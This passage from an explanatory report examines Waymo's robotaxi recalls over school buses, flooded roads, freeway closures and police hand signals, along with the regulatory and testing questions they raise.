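Waymo's cars also had repeated trouble with freeway closures. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

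Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. Accounts of the date differ because NHTSA's acknowledgement dates Waymo's report 12 June, while the first published version is dated 17 June and an amended version 2 July. In the first published version, Waymo promised a software remedy but gave little detail. In the amended version, it said the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

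The problem continued. Rivers reports that Waymo's later filing lists eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three match an incident described in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass the rolling road block described earlier and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

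California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, but the order became public only on 17 November. The DMV noted that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrections Waymo had made after the May incidents. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes a 17 November statement in which Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. This nationwide pause was voluntary, and Hogan dates it to 18 November.

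Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Each appears to include all 4,488 driverless cars. Some reports give the figure as 3,871, but that is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recalls also include the sixth generation, and the fleet had grown by then.

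| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm | Software update, complete by 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when they drive; a final remedy was still in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Freeway restriction, then a software update by 29 June |
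| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Freeway pause; a final remedy was still in development |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals at junctions | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 |

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but it moved after something briefly hid the officer from it. The reason is not in the press accounts of the recall, but perhaps the car treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction. A human driver would usually remember a raised hand after a lorry had passed in front of it.

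### A defect without a broken part

Engineers can usually find the bad part in a faulty airbag by cutting it open. Some cars in an airbag recall may have good airbags, so NHTSA's recall form asks for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. Waymo enters 100 percent because all its cars run the same software, although the problem appears on very few trips. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank in its school-bus, flood and construction filings, but explained the school-bus problem in the description of the defect.

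The defect in these cases is a pattern of behaviour in certain situations, so someone has to decide how many incidents make a pattern. For flooding, Waymo decided to recall its cars four days after a single incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo took longer to decide on a recall over school buses, where it compared its cars with human drivers.

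That comparison is relevant because human drivers often pass stopped school buses, as five did on 12 January. If Waymo's cars do so less often, replacing human drivers with them could make students safer even with the fault. The fault is still unacceptable, because a company can correct a mistake in all its cars at once and so has much less excuse for repeating it than thousands of separate drivers do. NHTSA can also treat unsafe behaviour as a defect without finding that the car is worse than a human driver.

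Identifying the cause is harder than recognising the pattern. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users shown alongside, and for a brief explanation of the decision behind each one. Waymo's readable list of objects helps with such a request, because an investigator could see if the car had labelled the bus correctly but predicted that it was about to move off. If the error came from the unreadable embeddings instead, NHTSA would depend on Waymo's own experiments to show which change caused the behaviour.

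The construction filing leaves open whether the cars had the wrong priorities, failed to recognise the zone, or both, and those faults need different corrections. If a car recognises the zone but gives more weight to the danger from a lorry behind it, engineers need to change that weighting. If it doesn't recognise the zone, they need to improve its perception and probably add training examples. Waymo tried to make both corrections in its update.

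### Why a fix may not generalise

Waymo first responded to the Phoenix incidents in part by giving its cars data on planned closures. This could prevent another car from missing the same kind of ramp sign, but the cars in the Bay Area entered by driving between cones. The June software update was broader, covering recognition, priorities and speed, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

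One explanation is that the update worked well on closures like those in April and May but less well on others. Road crews close lanes with many combinations of cones, barrels, signs, flashing arrows and police cars, and a network trained on more examples of one layout can still fail on another. This would be a typical failure of a learned system, but the public accounts of the November filing do not establish that it happened. The autumn cases may have had a new cause, or a later release may have brought back an old one. Waymo may also have driven many more freeway miles by then, in which case 11 entries could be a lower rate per mile than in the spring.

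Engineers cannot easily show that such a fix works before the cars go back on the road. Suppose the old software illegally passes one stopped school bus in 500. If the new version passes 100 buses on a test track without a mistake, that is little evidence of improvement, because the old version would have had an 82 percent chance of doing the same. Engineers would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is now below one in 500. Simulation can provide that many, but they are useful evidence only if they include the situations that confuse the car, such as a bus that keeps its stop arm out for a long time.

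A fix to hand-written software can also miss similar cases. A programmer who corrects a rule about cones may forget about barrels, but can read the new rule and work out which cases it covers. With a trained network, engineers can find that out only by testing.

A recall adds to the difficulty because Waymo can finish the fix before anyone outside the company checks it. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* quotes Ahmed Banafa, a technology analyst at San Jose State University, who asked whether Waymo would let a third party examine its fix. NHTSA can examine a fix afterwards, but it opened the school-bus query nearly a year after the update. By then the cars had probably received many newer releases, so the agency will have to work out which version the car was running in each incident.

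### Limiting where the cars drive

Waymo's quickest remedy was to reduce the operational design domain. On the day of the flood incident, it used weather-related limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when those roads might flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it that it had to file an amended report describing one.

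Unlike a software fix, a restriction does not require engineers to understand the fault first. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether the problem is in its perception, prediction or planner. Engineers can also confirm that the restriction works by checking where the cars went, which is much easier than estimating how often a network makes a rare mistake.

Restrictions work less well if the dangerous condition is hard to locate. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, but a flood can form where none was forecast. In November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, although the recall had concerned faster roads. A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Cars that avoid the freeway make longer trips on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists.

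School buses were a harder case because they stop on residential streets all over the city. Keeping cars away from them would have meant closing much of Austin to Waymo for several hours every school day. Many passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Even so, Waymo should have accepted the district's request for a limited period. By late November it had reason to doubt its corrections, because the district had recorded five incidents after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. A pause of a few weeks would have given the company time to test the new version in cars with a person at the wheel.

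### One update for every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, many of whom never bring their cars in. Waymo owns its fleet, and it took 12 days to update all 3,067 cars after the school-bus fault. For a company like this, a recall is mainly a public record of a repair. It gives NHTSA and the public a date, a description of the behaviour and the number of vehicles, which they can compare with how the cars behave afterwards.

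Fast software updates can also spread a fault. The August release reached most of the fleet within about four weeks, and the first event that Waymo links to the fault came soon after, on 22 September. Releasing software gradually should reveal common problems while few cars have the new version. It gives less protection against a problem that appears only beside a school bus, because those few cars may not meet enough buses to reveal it. A company can reduce this risk by testing each new version in every situation where a mistake could be deadly, even if the change seems unrelated. Waymo did not state in its filing which tests the August release had passed.

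In the seven entries on 18 May and the three on US 101, cars with the same software made the same mistake, as they did with the towed pickup. When one car enters a closed lane, the company needs to warn the others within minutes, before engineers know the cause. A temporary mark on the map could warn them, and the operational changes Waymo made in June may include something similar.

### Whether recalls show the process working

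Waymo presents its recalls as evidence that it is a responsible company. According to The Robot Report, its safety chief described the recall after the school-bus incidents as part of a commitment to continuous improvement. The filings partly support this view. Waymo detected the first event that it later connected with the school-bus fault through its own monitoring, and it restricted freeway driving in April and May before any regulator ordered it to. It has reported no injuries from the school-bus or closed-lane incidents. If regulators treated every recall as a disgrace, companies would have a reason to classify fewer faults as defects.

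Critics reply that the public is finding the failures. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the violations, and the district's lawyers told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a couple in the Bay Area described a Waymo car speeding through a construction zone.

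The critics have the stronger case on these faults. School buses, roadworks and police officers directing traffic are ordinary parts of driving, and a human learner has to know about them before getting a licence. A company should have strong evidence that its cars can handle them before it removes the driver, and should produce that evidence again when it changes the software. No developer can anticipate everything, though, and a company may reasonably discover some problems, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, only on the road.

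Waymo's low crash rate does not refute this criticism because it excludes violations that end without a collision. The school-bus filing notes that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That is some protection, but the law requires drivers to stop so that a child's safety does not depend on someone braking in time.

California's approach handles uncertain fixes better than a federal recall does. The DMV will keep its freeway restriction until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, whereas in June Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready. The DMV will still rely heavily on data from Waymo, and its decision applies only in California, so Waymo could resume freeway driving in Phoenix sooner.

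Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes by late November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). In the meantime, the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.
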